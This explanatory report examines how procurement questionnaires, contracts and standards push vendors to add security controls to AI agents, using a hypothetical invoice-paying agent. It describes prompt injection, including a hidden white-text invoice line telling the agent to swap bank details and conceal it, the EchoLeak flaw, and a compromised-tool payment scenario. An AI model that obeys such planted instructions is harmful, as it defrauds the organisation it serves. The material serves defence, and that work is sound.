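# Procurement requirements and the adoption of AI security controls by enterprises

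## How enterprises buy AI software and where security controls fit

Enterprise procurement is how a company or public body chooses a supplier, agrees terms and later decides whether to keep buying. When the product contains AI, security staff usually take part, because the software may read confidential data or act on the buyer's behalf. They look for controls, which are technical or organisational measures that lower a security risk, such as a limit on what an AI system may do. The vendor is the company that sells the software, and the deployer is the organisation that runs it in its own work, whether it bought the system or built it.

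A buyer can make a security control a procurement requirement, a condition that the vendor must meet to win or keep the contract. The buyer can write the condition itself or take it from a standard, a published list of controls or management duties against which an assessor can judge an organisation. This raises the questions of whether controls spread because buyers ask for them, and whether they fail to spread when no standard includes them. A strong answer to the second is that enterprises have no reason to add a control that is missing from the standards. Testing that answer requires knowing who makes which decisions during a purchase and who can install each control.

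In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer of industrial pumps buys a payment agent. (An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools as well as producing text.) The agent reads suppliers' emails, compares each invoice with the purchase order and prepares a payment in the accounting system. Its vendor built it on another company's language model and runs it on rented cloud servers. An invoice then arrives with a line addressed to the agent in white type on a white background. The line states that the supplier's bank account has changed, gives a new number and adds that there is no need to tell the staff.

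### The stages of a purchase

In June 2023, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators issued the *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, which sets out the stages of a purchase and who decides at each. The stages are planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, monitoring and termination. The guidance lacks the force of law even for banks, and it doesn't cover companies in other industries, such as manufacturers. But large purchases in those industries follow much the same order, so the guidance is a usable outline of how they proceed.

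The manufacturer's purchase starts with a business request. The head of accounts payable wants invoices processed faster, and the finance director finds the money. At this point the decision belongs to finance. In a bank, the board may also approve the plan if the purchase supports a critical activity, one whose failure would seriously hurt the bank or its customers.

Next, someone in security or risk management assigns the purchase to a risk tier based on how much harm it could do, often using a form that the business team filled in. The tier determines how closely reviewers examine the product, so a mistake here can have serious consequences. If the form describes the payment agent as "email software", the vendor may get only a short list of routine questions, with none about payments.

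The security team then sends a security questionnaire, and the vendor answers its questions about controls before signing. Ordinary questionnaires don't suit AI agents well. TechTarget's *AI agents in enterprise software* argues that buyers designed their evaluation processes for software with predefined workflows, and suggests asking which transactions the agent can execute without human review, what payment values need a person's approval, and how the platform prevents prompt injection. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for cloud security, includes a questionnaire for assessing AI vendors with its *AI Controls Matrix* (2025). If the vendor will not answer, the buyer's options under the Federal Reserve guidance include finding the information elsewhere, adding its own controls, and choosing a different vendor.

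Questionnaire answers are the vendor's own claims, so a security or compliance reviewer also asks for outside evidence. An attestation is an auditor's report on whether stated controls exist and worked; software companies usually provide a SOC 2 report. A certification is a formal finding by an accredited body that an organisation meets a standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. The reviewer has to check whether the document covers the product being sold, since a SOC 2 report on the vendor's hosting might leave out the payment agent entirely. Even a report with the right scope does not assess the customer's own configuration, so the Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors of AI customers to confirm that those customers do not rely solely on their providers' audits.

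Lawyers and procurement staff negotiate the contract, and the security team supplies the terms it wants. These can include a right to audit the vendor, a duty to report breaches and limits on subcontractors. Once a preference is in the contract, it becomes a full procurement requirement because breaking it has consequences. If the buyer lacks the bargaining power to get its terms, the Federal Reserve guidance suggests working out whether the remaining risk is acceptable and, if it isn't, going to another vendor, doing the work in-house or, in some cases, negotiating as a group with other buyers. Management accepts the remaining risk, but for higher-risk contracts the board should know of it and may have to approve.

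Renewal is the natural time for a subscription buyer to add requirements that nobody thought of in the first contract. The bank guidance has no stage called renewal, but it recommends monitoring throughout the relationship, reviewing signed contracts periodically, and renegotiating them if new risks appear. Finance and procurement mostly run renewal negotiations. Whether the security team has any influence probably depends on whether anything has gone wrong since the purchase and on how much it would cost to switch vendors.

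In *Cross-Functional AI Risks Are Driving Security Purchase Decisions Well Beyond the CISO*, a note from the research firm Gartner, Heyman (2026) warns security vendors that a pitch aimed only at the chief information security officer will stall or fail, because a committee of executives shares the purchasing decision. The note is sales advice and doesn't count purchases, but it is consistent with the spread of roles in the bank guidance. A security team that wants a control must therefore persuade colleagues who are mainly thinking about invoices.

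### Prompt injection

The white line in the invoice is a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads so that the system will follow them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes the problem to how language models work. The developer's instructions and the outsider's text go into one prompt, and the model predicts the next token, a small piece of text, from everything that came before. Nothing inside the model marks which passages are commands and which are data.

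Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, a much older attack on databases that has a proper fix. Developers can send an outsider's text in a form that the database engine will never execute as a command. Language models have no equivalent fix, and David C thinks it quite possible that they never will. The sensible aim is therefore to make prompt injection attacks rarer and less damaging, and buyers should distrust any product that claims to "stop" them.

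Several people have imagined the invoice version of the attack. Klerk.ru's *Счет с подменой реквизитов, который видит только ИИ* ("An invoice with swapped bank details that only the AI sees"), a post on a Russian accounting site, describes nearly the same white-on-white message to an agent that drafts payments. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a related flaw in a real product, the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. A crafted email could use Copilot to extract data from a user's mail, files and chats. The user did not have to click on anything, only ask Copilot a question later. Collard (2026), in *Beware the poisoned prompt*, writing as an executive of the security company KnowBe4, calls this a "devastating reality". According to Klerk.ru, Microsoft had already fixed the flaw in May and said that nobody had exploited it. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence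 that this kind of attack is possible, but not that it has caused losses.

Governments have also issued advice on AI agents. Australia's national cyber security centre wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), one of the American co-authors, announced it on 1 May. One scenario in the guidance concerns a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges and approves payments, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action. The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The manufacturer's purchase is hard to reconcile with that advice. The best argument for it is that preparing a payment is different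 from making one, but this holds only if the controls stop the agent from making payments.

### The security layers

A security layer is the part of an AI system where a control acts. The payment agent has six layers. Most of the controls below appear in the six agencies' guidance.

Infrastructure means the servers and networks on which the agent runs. One control here is isolation, in which the agent works in a closed-off environment and cannot write to its own logs. This keeps a hijacked agent from reaching neighbouring systems or erasing the record of what it did, though it does nothing about the white line itself.

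The data layer is the information that the agent reads and relies on. The manufacturer can treat the supplier record in its accounting system as the only valid source of bank details, and let staff change that record only after calling the supplier on a number already on file. The account number in the malicious invoice then conflicts with the record, which gives someone a reason to investigate.

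At the model layer, developers can train the language model on examples of attacks so that it follows planted instructions less often. How much this helps varies. The Klerk.ru post describes the best models as fairly hard to fool and small, cheap ones as noticeably easier, but it relies on personal experience and gives no measurements.

Input and output filtering checks text entering and leaving the model. A filter could catch the white type, or a sentence that reads like an order to the agent, but attackers can rephrase to get past it. David C warns in particular against blocking known bad phrases, since the same instruction can be worded in endless ways.

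Agent permissions determine which tools the agent may use and with what authority. The payment agent could be allowed to draft a payment but not to release one or edit a supplier's record. David C puts most weight on safeguards of this kind, which ordinary software enforces whatever the model outputs, and passes on the rule that a model processing a party's text should hold only that party's privileges. A stranger who emails the accounts department can't change bank details there, so the agent shouldn't be able to change them while it reads the stranger's email.

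The remaining check is the person who approves the drafts, and a clerk with several hundred to clear in a morning can easily miss one wrong account number. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Accounts Payable Fraud in the Age of AI*, a survey of 150 US treasury and finance executives, found that only 12% strongly agreed that their approval controls keep up with the speed and volume of payments. That figure may overstate the problem, because PYMNTS ran the survey with a payments vendor and "strongly agree" is a high standard.

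Monitoring is the last layer. The system logs each action the agent attempts and alerts someone to unusual ones. Attackers usually need several tries to get the wording right, as David C points out, and failed tool calls can expose them early. If the white line prompts the agent to edit the supplier record and the permissions block the edit, a person should review that failure the same day.

### Who can add which control

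Microsoft tells customers of its AI services that whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security, though a provider may offer a control as a setting for the customer to configure. The manufacturer bought the payment agent as a finished service, so under this rule of thumb the duties are divided as follows.

| Layer | Control | Who can add it | What each side does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
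| Infrastructure | Isolation | Vendor only | The vendor and its cloud host separate the agent; the manufacturer has no access to the servers |
| Data | Phone check before bank details change | Deployer only | The manufacturer's staff own the supplier record and make the call |
| Model | Training against attacks | Vendor side only | The model's developer does the training; the agent's vendor chooses the model |
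| Filtering | Scan for hidden instructions | Vendor, inside the product | The manufacturer can add a mail filter in front, but cannot inspect the full prompt |
| Agent permissions | Draft-only access with human approval | Both | The vendor builds the setting; the manufacturer switches it on, sets the amounts and staffs the approvals |
| Monitoring | Logs and alerts | Both | The vendor records actions and exports the logs; the manufacturer reads them and responds |

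The rows that need action from both the vendor and the manufacturer are awkward for a buyer, because a vendor can truthfully say it supports approval limits while the manufacturer's limit stays at its default, which might be no limit at all. If the manufacturer had built the agent itself on rented servers, it would be responsible for most of the vendor's column.

The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), tries to settle such divisions in advance. It gives the example of a prompt injection that exposes personal data from a customer-service chatbot. The model's developer is accountable for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses, and the cloud platform provider for containing the damage. The application's developer is accountable for guardrails, input checks and access to data. The deploying organisation is accountable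 for classifying its data, deciding what the chatbot may reach and having an incident plan.

The framework's principle is that each component should have exactly one accountable party. This is a good principle, but it is hard to apply to the payment agent. For a finished service, CoSAI assigns the user's raw input to the customer and retrieved documents to the application's developer. A supplier's invoice could be described as either input that someone forwarded to the agent's inbox or a document that the agent fetched, and the accountable party changes with the description. The contract should settle who is accountable before an invoice like this one arrives.

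### Requirements pass along a chain

The manufacturer is also a vendor, because it sells pumps. Suppose one of its buyers is a water utility with a strict security department. The utility may send its own questionnaire asking how the manufacturer controls the AI systems that handle its orders and payments. The manufacturer can answer part of the questionnaire alone, but for the rest it has to ask the payment agent's vendor, which must in turn ask the model's developer and the cloud host.

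This double role is normal. CoSAI notes that an application developer is both a provider to its users and a customer of the companies that supply its models and platforms. The Cloud Security Alliance publishes separate guidelines for five roles: model provider, orchestrated service provider (which supplies the platform that connects models to a company's systems), application provider, AI customer and cloud service provider. One company can hold several of these roles at once.

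A buyer can extend a requirement up the supply chain through a flow-down, a contract term that obliges a vendor to impose the requirement on its own suppliers. The buyer has less control over suppliers further up the chain. The Federal Reserve guidance says that a bank has less control over subcontractors' work because it has no direct relationship with them, and that it may want the right to forbid particular subcontractors or to leave without penalty if the vendor's arrangements break the contract. The water utility has no contract with the company that trained the payment agent's model, so its requirement reaches that company only if the manufacturer and then the agent's vendor each write it into their own agreements.

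## Why a purchasing requirement changes what a vendor builds

The vendor of the manufacturer's payment agent could build a setting that lets the agent draft payments but never release them. The vendor's decision depends on what the setting costs, what losses it would prevent for the vendor, and how many sales the vendor would lose without it. A procurement requirement mostly changes the number of lost sales. Economists developed much of the theory long before anyone sold AI agents, using examples such as used cars, cash machines and home repairs.

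### Quality that buyers cannot see

A buyer learns little about a draft-only setting from a sales demonstration, because the agent looks the same with or without it until somebody attacks. Akerlof explained how this kind of ignorance affects a market in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), and Anderson retells the argument in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). In Anderson's example, a used-car market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones ("lemons") worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which, so buyers offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, and when buyers notice that only lemons are left, the price drops to $1,000.

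Akerlof's own model has a more extreme result. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car of quality x at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so every car ought to be sold. But at a price p, only owners of cars with quality below p will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. The average car is then worth 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, to a buyer, which is less than the price. This is true at every price, so nobody trades.

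Unlike a car owner, a software vendor decides how good its product will be. Akerlof covers this case too. If buyers judge by the market average, the reward for good quality goes mainly to sellers as a group, so each has an incentive to sell something worse. A vendor that spends heavily on permission limits that buyers can't see slightly improves the reputation of payment agents in general but bears the whole cost itself. Anderson thought this was why bad security products tend to drive out good ones even in fairly competitive markets.

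Some evidence suggests that quality is hidden from AI buyers. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 forms that AI vendors had filled in for the GovAI Coalition, a group of mostly US state and local governments. One of the form's 23 open questions is about performance, but twenty-one of the vendors reported no performance results, and one that did cited 90% accuracy "based on internal testing". The forms are voluntary and often public, so vendors may well tell a serious buyer more in private. The forms also cover accuracy more than security, but I expect security to be harder for buyers to see, since it depends on what an attacker tries.

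Partial information can help buyers. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) gave 330 people 30 decisions each, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, and let them delegate any decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. Participants who knew nothing about the systems picked bad ones about as often as if they had chosen at random. Those who could see each system's accuracy, but not a second quality score, avoided bad systems more often. They also earned more, but when most of the systems were bad, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. The participants were ordinary people playing for small stakes, not security teams, but the result suggests that an incomplete questionnaire is worth sending, and that it will help least in a young market where most products lack the control.

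Akerlof lists several institutions that counteract the effects of hidden quality, including guarantees, brand names and licensing. Software buyers have rough equivalents in contract warranties, well-known suppliers and certifications. But brand names are a doubtful substitute for knowledge of a product's quality. Anderson points out that managers often buy products they know to be inferior from big suppliers because nobody gets fired for it.

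### A rule for when a control pays

Suppose that some buyers can tell whether a control exists and refuse to buy without it. A vendor that cares only about money then adds the control when

L + N·s·m > c

Here c is the control's yearly cost, and L is the yearly loss the vendor itself avoids by having it, such as cleanup costs after an attack. N is the number of deals the vendor could win in a year, s is the share of buyers who refuse to buy without the control, and m is the vendor's margin on each deal. The vendor would therefore lose N·s·m in margin each year by leaving the control out.

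The numbers that follow are invented. In this example, the control costs the vendor $600,000 a year and saves it $150,000 in losses. The vendor has 40 possible deals a year, each with a margin of $100,000.

- If no buyer asks, s is 0 and the control brings in only the $150,000. It costs $450,000 more than that, so the vendor leaves it out.
- All 40 deals together are worth 40 × $100,000 = $4,000,000. To cover the missing $450,000, s must exceed $450,000 ÷ $4,000,000, which is 11.25%.
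- In whole deals, four insistent buyers (10%) are too few and five (12.5%) are enough.

A small minority of buyers can change the product for everyone if the vendor sells one version to all of them. A manufacturer that buys the same product might get a draft-only setting because a few banks insisted on it.

The value of L depends heavily on who pays when something goes wrong. Anderson's example is cash machine fraud. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless, which eventually led to epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud while spending less on security. A payment agent's vendor is somewhat like the British banks, because money that the agent sends to a thief leaves the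 manufacturer's account. Unless the contract makes the vendor pay, the vendor's L may be little more than some support work and a few lost renewals.

The rule also contradicts the claim that enterprises have no reason to add a control missing from the standards. Such a control probably has a low s, but it still has an L. If L were $700,000 instead of $150,000, the vendor would build the control even if no customer requested it. The manufacturer, as a deployer, can apply the same rule to its own controls. Phoning suppliers before changing their bank details is cheap and the manufacturer bears the full loss from fraud, so the check could easily be worth its cost even if no customer ever asks about it. Evidence is needed to determine whether firms actually behave this way.

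### When documents are cheaper than the control

The rule assumes that a buyer who insists on a control gets one. But a vendor can instead opt for paper compliance, meeting the requirement in documents without a control that works in practice. It might write a policy on payment approvals, answer "yes" on the questionnaire and leave the agent unchanged.

Let this cost $50,000 a year, and let a quarter of buyers insist on the control. That is 10 deals, worth $1,000,000 in margin. Compared with doing nothing, and if no buyer notices the difference:

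- Paper compliance earns $1,000,000 − $50,000 = $950,000.
- The real control earns $1,000,000 + $150,000 − $600,000 = $550,000.

The vendor is $400,000 better off with the documents. Suppose that buyers detect a share d of paper compliance before they sign, and that the vendor loses those deals. The vendor then earns (1 − d) × $1,000,000 − $50,000 from paper compliance, which is less than the $550,000 it would earn with the real control only if buyers detect more than 40% of paper compliance.

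The required detection rate changes with the number of buyers who ask:

| Buyers who insist (s) | Margin at stake | Real control earns | Undetected paper compliance earns | Detection needed for the real control to win |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | $0 | −$450,000 | −$50,000 | Neither pays |
| 10% | $400,000 | −$50,000 | $350,000 | No rate is high enough |
| 15% | $600,000 | $150,000 | $550,000 | Over 67% |
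| 25% | $1,000,000 | $550,000 | $950,000 | Over 40% |
| 50% | $2,000,000 | $1,550,000 | $1,950,000 | Over 20% |

In the 10% row, enough buyers ask for the control to make the documents profitable, but too few to pay for building it. Weak demand can therefore lead a vendor to produce paperwork without improving security. Even if all these buyers became excellent at detecting a missing control, the vendor would give up their business rather than build it.

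A contract can lower the detection rate that buyers need. Suppose a buyer that discovers paper compliance also collects $100,000 in damages, the same as the vendor's margin on the deal. Each discovery now costs the vendor twice as much, and at s = 25% the required detection rate falls from 40% to 20%. The damages work like Akerlof's guarantee, moving the risk of poor quality from the buyer to the seller.

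A vendor can also comply halfway, by building a control that works only while somebody is checking. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, found that nursing homes responded strongly to a central quality inspection, but that nearly all of the response disappeared as soon as the inspection ended. A software vendor could similarly set strict permission limits for an audit and loose ones for customers. The inspection ratings still predicted which homes were better, so a check that firms can prepare for still has some value. How often software audits catch this kind of compliance is a separate empirical question.

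### How a shared standard raises demand

Buyers who worry about the same risk may ask for different controls. Suppose 12 of the vendor's 40 possible customers are worried about payment agents. Three want approval limits, three want a separate approval system, three want special logs and three want the agent to run on its own server. Each control costs $600,000 and saves the vendor $150,000, as before. Three buyers, or 7.5% of the total, bring in $300,000 in margin, so each control returns $450,000, which is less than it costs. The vendor builds none of them, although 30% of its possible customers wanted a control for this risk.

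If all 12 take their requirement from one standard and ask for approval limits, s for that control is 30%. The control now returns $1,200,000 + $150,000 = $1,350,000, so the vendor builds it, even though the number of worried buyers hasn't changed. Some of the other 28 may also adopt the requirement, because copying a line from a published standard is much easier than working out what a payment agent should be forbidden to do.

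A shared standard also has drawbacks. A buyer that would have written a tougher condition may settle for the standard one. Consultants can also sell the same policy templates to every vendor, which makes paper compliance cheaper. If the cost of paper compliance falls from $50,000 to $20,000, the detection rate needed at s = 25% rises from 40% to 43%. A shared standard probably more than offsets this small increase by giving assessors one fixed thing to test, which makes detection easier.

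### How money moves from unlisted controls to listed ones

A requirement can also weaken controls that it doesn't mention. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) makes the classic argument. It examines why home remodelling contracts so rarely reward finishing on time, even though delays are common and infuriating, and commercial building contracts often include such terms.

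Their answer is that a homeowner can measure the finishing date but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. In their model, a contractor on a fixed fee is willing to do a certain amount of work and will divide it between speed and care however the homeowner likes. A bonus for speed makes an hour spent on speed earn more than an hour spent on care, so the contractor puts every hour into speed. The model also assumes that a job done with no care is worthless, so the homeowner does best with no bonus, even though the finishing date matters and is easy to check.

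Buyers of AI software are in a similar position if they can check the controls on a list but not the rest of the vendor's security work. Suppose a vendor has a security budget of $600,000, enough for one of two controls. Approval limits would save it $150,000 a year, and a check on outside tools before the agent uses them would save it $700,000. While no buyer asks for either, the vendor builds the tool check because it saves more. Then a standard lists approval limits but not the tool check, and a quarter of buyers start to require the listed controls. Approval limits now return $1,150,000, compared with $700,000 for the tool check, so the vendor builds approval limits instead.

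The vendor's own avoided losses have fallen from $700,000 to $150,000. That doesn't prove security got worse overall, because L excludes buyers' losses, which approval limits may reduce a great deal. The example also assumes a fixed budget. Both controls pay for themselves, so a vendor that could find another $600,000 would build both. A firm that can't hire enough security engineers is closer to the fixed-budget case.

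Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found this kind of shift in practice, again in nursing homes. After a mandatory programme began publishing quality scores, the homes improved on the scored measures and got worse on unscored ones. Lu found no evidence that the homes had cut what they put into quality, which suggests that they had moved effort towards the scored measures. They had a commercial reason to do so, because demand had become sensitive to the published scores.

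I expect the effect to be weaker in software. Nurses must provide each hour of care anew, but a vendor can build a permission limit once, sell it to every customer, and spend much of the next year's budget on something else. Building one control can also make another easier to build. For example, if a vendor adds detailed logs to satisfy a standard, it could then be fairly easy to add an alarm for strange payments that the standard doesn't list. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when work on a measured task makes an unmeasured one easier, the case for rewarding the measured task gets stronger.

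### Controls that protect someone other than the buyer

So far the buyer has had a good reason to ask for limits on an agent's permissions, because they mainly protect the company that runs it. If the payment agent cannot release money, the manufacturer keeps its money. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026), like David C, emphasizes limiting the damage an agent can do, which gives an informed buyer another reason to insist on such limits.

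Other controls mainly protect third parties. Some guard against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let whoever holds them run a copy. Others filter out misuse by blocking requests for help with, say, a cyber attack. The likely victims of a stolen or misused model have no part in the purchase, and the manufacturer's agent would pay invoices just as well after someone stole the model it runs on.

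An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a deal. Anderson repeats the economist Hal Varian's example that computer users might happily spend $100 on anti-virus software to protect themselves, but are unlikely to spend even $1 to stop attackers using their machines against Amazon or Microsoft. Company buyers may be no more willing to pay to protect strangers, and a purchasing manager who does may have to justify the expense to the finance director.

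The vendor's calculation leaves out harm to outsiders. Suppose that a misuse filter costs $600,000 a year, saves the vendor $150,000 and prevents $5 million of such harm. Two of the 40 buyers insist on it, perhaps because they worry about their own reputation. Their business is worth $200,000 to the vendor, so the filter returns $350,000 in total. The vendor therefore doesn't build it, although it would prevent more than eight times its cost in harm. Some buyers may even prefer a product without the filter, since AI systems sometimes refuse innocent requests, and the vendor loses another $100,000 for every customer who leaves for that reason.

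Weight theft is a more mixed case, because it also hurts the developer. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that training a frontier model takes hundreds of millions of dollars and that a thief gets the model's capabilities without doing the research. L could therefore be large enough to justify strong protection even if no customer asks for it. But L covers only the developer's share of the harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people who stole a closed model would face none of the reputational, legal or commercial constraints that encourage its developer to deploy it safely. A developer that considers only its own loss will therefore spend too little on protection from everyone else's point of view. The report finds that security varies across the industry, and that some developers have made no public commitments on protecting weights. It also identifies no confirmed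 public case of weight theft as of December 2025, which must make L hard to estimate.

Gertz and Kilcrease (2026), in *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, expect companies and governments to be more cautious AI customers than consumers are. That is plausible, but companies mostly worry about their own risks, so their caution should raise demand for permission limits much more than for misuse filters. Gertz and Kilcrease propose remedies including clearer legal liability and government purchasing. Liability raises L by making the vendor pay for some of the harm to outsiders. Government purchasing can raise s because governments have reasons to care about people who aren't party to the contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that if it were clearer who owns AI-related risks, downstream businesses would have a financial reason to prefer audited models. It also treats direct mandates as a hedge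 in case market forces prove too weak.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule ignores differences in how much deals are worth and in how much losing one hurts the vendor. A single large customer with a margin of $450,000 could be almost enough to justify the control in the first example. But a vendor with more customers than it can serve loses little when one goes elsewhere. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025), which is about US defence purchasing, stresses that AI firms have many potential buyers and that the Department of Defense has to consider how attractive a customer it is. A buyer with unusual demands may lose the vendor and not get the control.

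The share s also depends on competitors. If no payment agent on the market has a draft-only setting, a buyer that insists on one must do without an agent, and many will drop the requirement. Once one vendor offers the setting, buyers can refuse the others much more easily, and s can rise sharply for every vendor that still lacks it. The rule takes s as given, so it doesn't explain why the first vendor adds the setting. That vendor might do so to win customers from its rivals, which would increase N, or because buyers will pay more for the safer product, which would increase m.

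The calculation also leaves out time. Anderson argued that in markets where a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, being early is so valuable that it is rational to ship first and fix the security in a later version. A control that delays a launch by three months could cost far more than the $600,000 in the budget. Finally, the vendor has to guess most of these numbers. It knows which deals it lost but may not know why, and if a buyer chooses a competitor because of a missing control without saying so, the vendor's estimate of s doesn't rise.

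## How questionnaires and contracts carry a requirement to the vendor

The manufacturer's security team wants a payment agent that can draft payments but never release them. The team first raises this requirement in a security questionnaire, where the vendor describes its product. The team then needs a contract that gives the manufacturer some remedy if that description is false. The requirement can be lost at either step or between them.

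### The main questionnaires

The team can save work by starting from a published form, such as the Cloud Security Alliance's Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (CAIQ) for cloud software. TechTarget's *CAIQ (Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire)* describes it as a series of yes-or-no questions that buyers can customise. According to Rescana, which sells vendor-review software, the current edition has one question for each of 197 control objectives, with a text field where the vendor justifies its answer.

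The Alliance has had a separate form for AI, the AI-CAIQ, since October 2025. Its questions map to the AI Controls Matrix, as the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM and AI-CAIQ FAQ* (2025) explains, and a company can use them to assess itself or its vendors. The newest edition, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026), came out in June and has a section for justifying answers and giving evidence. Its published sample question is "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" The payment agent's vendor could truthfully answer yes and still let the agent release payments.

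Banks and other large companies often use the Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire (SIG) from Shared Assessments, a membership organisation for people who manage supplier risk. Shared Assessments' *Coming Soon* (2025) reports that the SIG has thousands of users. The form gained its first AI section in the 2024 edition, according to State of AI, a website that summarises industry material. Rescana reports that the 2025 edition added explicit questions on AI governance and a reference to ISO/IEC 42001. For 2026, according to *SIG 2026* by Mitratech, which licenses the form, Shared Assessments made AI governance a standard requirement and added new questions but no new risk area. Shared Assessments now belongs to OneTrust, which sells risk-management software, although Shared Assessments' *Preserving Trust* (2026) promises that its members will still guide it.

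Universities have their own form, the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit (HECVAT), which dates from 2016. EDUCAUSE, the association for university technology staff, announced new and updated AI questions in February 2025 (*HECVAT 4*). According to SaltyCloud's *HECVAT 4*, the AI questions are conditional, so vendors of software without AI can skip them. However, a vendor that adds an AI feature a year after filling in the form may never have answered them.

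### What evidence an AI question can draw

Some questions mainly establish facts that the buyer needs to ask better follow-up questions. Delinea's *Essential AI questions for a comprehensive vendor security assessment*, a sample list from a security vendor, includes "Do you transmit or ingest data to an external Large Language Model (LLM)?" The payment agent's vendor has to answer yes. The manufacturer would then want the model developer's name, a diagram showing which parts of each email leave the vendor's systems, and the terms on which the developer may keep the data. Delinea also suggests asking for the "name, version, and type" of each model.

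HECVAT question AILM-01 is much more relevant to the white line in the invoice. *Default AI Permission Restrictions*, an unofficial guide from HECVAT Pro, explains that the question is about whether the AI starts with minimal permissions and gets more only when it needs them, and lists its weight as ten out of ten. For the payment agent, good evidence would be a list of the rights attached to its account in the accounting system, with no right to release money. A live test would be better still, with a reviewer telling the agent to release a one-dollar payment and the accounting system refusing it. HECVAT Pro warns that companies often control who may use the AI but ignore what the AI can do once someone is using it, so a vendor might answer AILM-01 by describing its passwords instead of the agent's permissions.

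The Cloud Security Alliance's matrix has a control that reads, in full, "Establish security boundaries for agents." Almost any vendor could say yes to that. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) makes the control useful by telling auditors to request a list of the agent's roles, the interfaces it can call and the actions it may take, along with proof that technical measures enforce those limits. Auditors should also search the logs for unapproved tool calls and check whether sensitive actions require step-by-step confirmation. The manufacturer can ask for the same material before it signs.

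Another control in the matrix calls for mechanisms that let the model "clearly distinguish" the user's instructions from data and from the system's own instructions. As David C pointed out, language models have no such internal boundary. A vendor can mark off the invoice text with special formatting, which is one of the techniques auditors look for. This probably helps, but answering yes overstates what the marking does. A vendor that answers "partly" and describes its tests gives better information than one that answers yes, but it may well score lower.

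### Who answers, and what happens to a weak answer

At a large vendor, security or compliance staff fill in the questionnaire, using a library of approved answers. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives customers its completed HECVAT on demand, including a short version with answers to more than 70 questions. At a small vendor, the person trying to close the sale may fill in the questionnaire. State of AI's *When a Customer Sends You an AI Questionnaire* treats deadline pressure as the main danger, since an overstated yes can later count as a representation in the contract.

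Software increasingly writes the answers to questionnaires. The *March 25 Release* notes from ProcessUnity, which makes vendor-review software, describe an AI feature that completes assessments from the documents a vendor supplies, and a planned extension that would make the process nearly automatic. Buyers have started to use AI too. At an August 2026 event, EDUCAUSE (2026) taught university staff to analyse HECVAT responses with generative AI and produce follow-up questions. This could help buyers a lot if the AI detects contradictions between answers. But when one model summarises a policy document and another grades the summary, nobody has looked at the product. A reviewer who gives a vendor's file to a language model could also be misled by the trick used in the invoice, since the file could contain white text recommending approval.

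A weak answer does not have to end the purchase. Suppose the payment agent's vendor replies that approval limits are "planned for next year". The manufacturer could wait, or sign with a delivery date in the contract. It could also give the agent a read-only account in the accounting system and have a clerk enter each payment. That would block the attack's most damaging outcome from the first day, but it would lose much of the time the agent was supposed to save. Or management could accept the risk, which would cost the least if nothing went wrong.

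Some vendors refuse to answer questionnaires. In *HECVAT*, a 2021 thread on the EDUCAUSE Security Discussion mailing list, a university employee called refusal a red flag and said the vendors who refused were new to the market or to higher education and had immature security programmes. Another vendor had scored itself and returned the form as a PDF. These are one person's experiences from before the current wave of AI products, but they suggest that a young company's refusal is a sign of an immature security programme. A very large company may refuse only because it doesn't need the sale.

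### How often buyers ask, and how long it takes

Nobody seems to have done independent research on how often buyers ask about AI security, how far they trust the answers or how long the reviews take. State of AI reports that large buyers add 20 to 40 AI questions to their ordinary review before renewing a contract. The figure is rough at best. The same page dates the SIG's AI section to 2026, which contradicts both Mitratech and another page on the same site.

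State of AI reports that answering a questionnaire takes 20 to 40 hours and adds a delay of four to eight weeks. These figures come mostly from companies that sell automation, which have a reason to make the manual process look slow. They are still plausible for a form with hundreds of rows. Rescana says that buyers often send the long version of the SIG to every vendor regardless of risk, and calls this the most common misuse of the form.

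There is only indirect evidence about whether buyers trust vendors' answers. The university employee on the mailing list generally asked for data-protection terms in the contract even when a vendor had completed the HECVAT. Buyers who fully believed the answers would need such terms less.

### Contract terms that make an answer binding

A yes on a questionnaire may have no legal force. Many contracts state that the signed text is the entire agreement, which can exclude anything the vendor wrote earlier. The usual remedy is to attach the answers to the contract and add a warranty, a promise that they are true. How long that promise lasts depends on its wording. If the vendor warrants "The agent cannot release payments" only as of signing, the fact that it was true that day is enough, unless the vendor also undertakes to keep it true throughout the contract.

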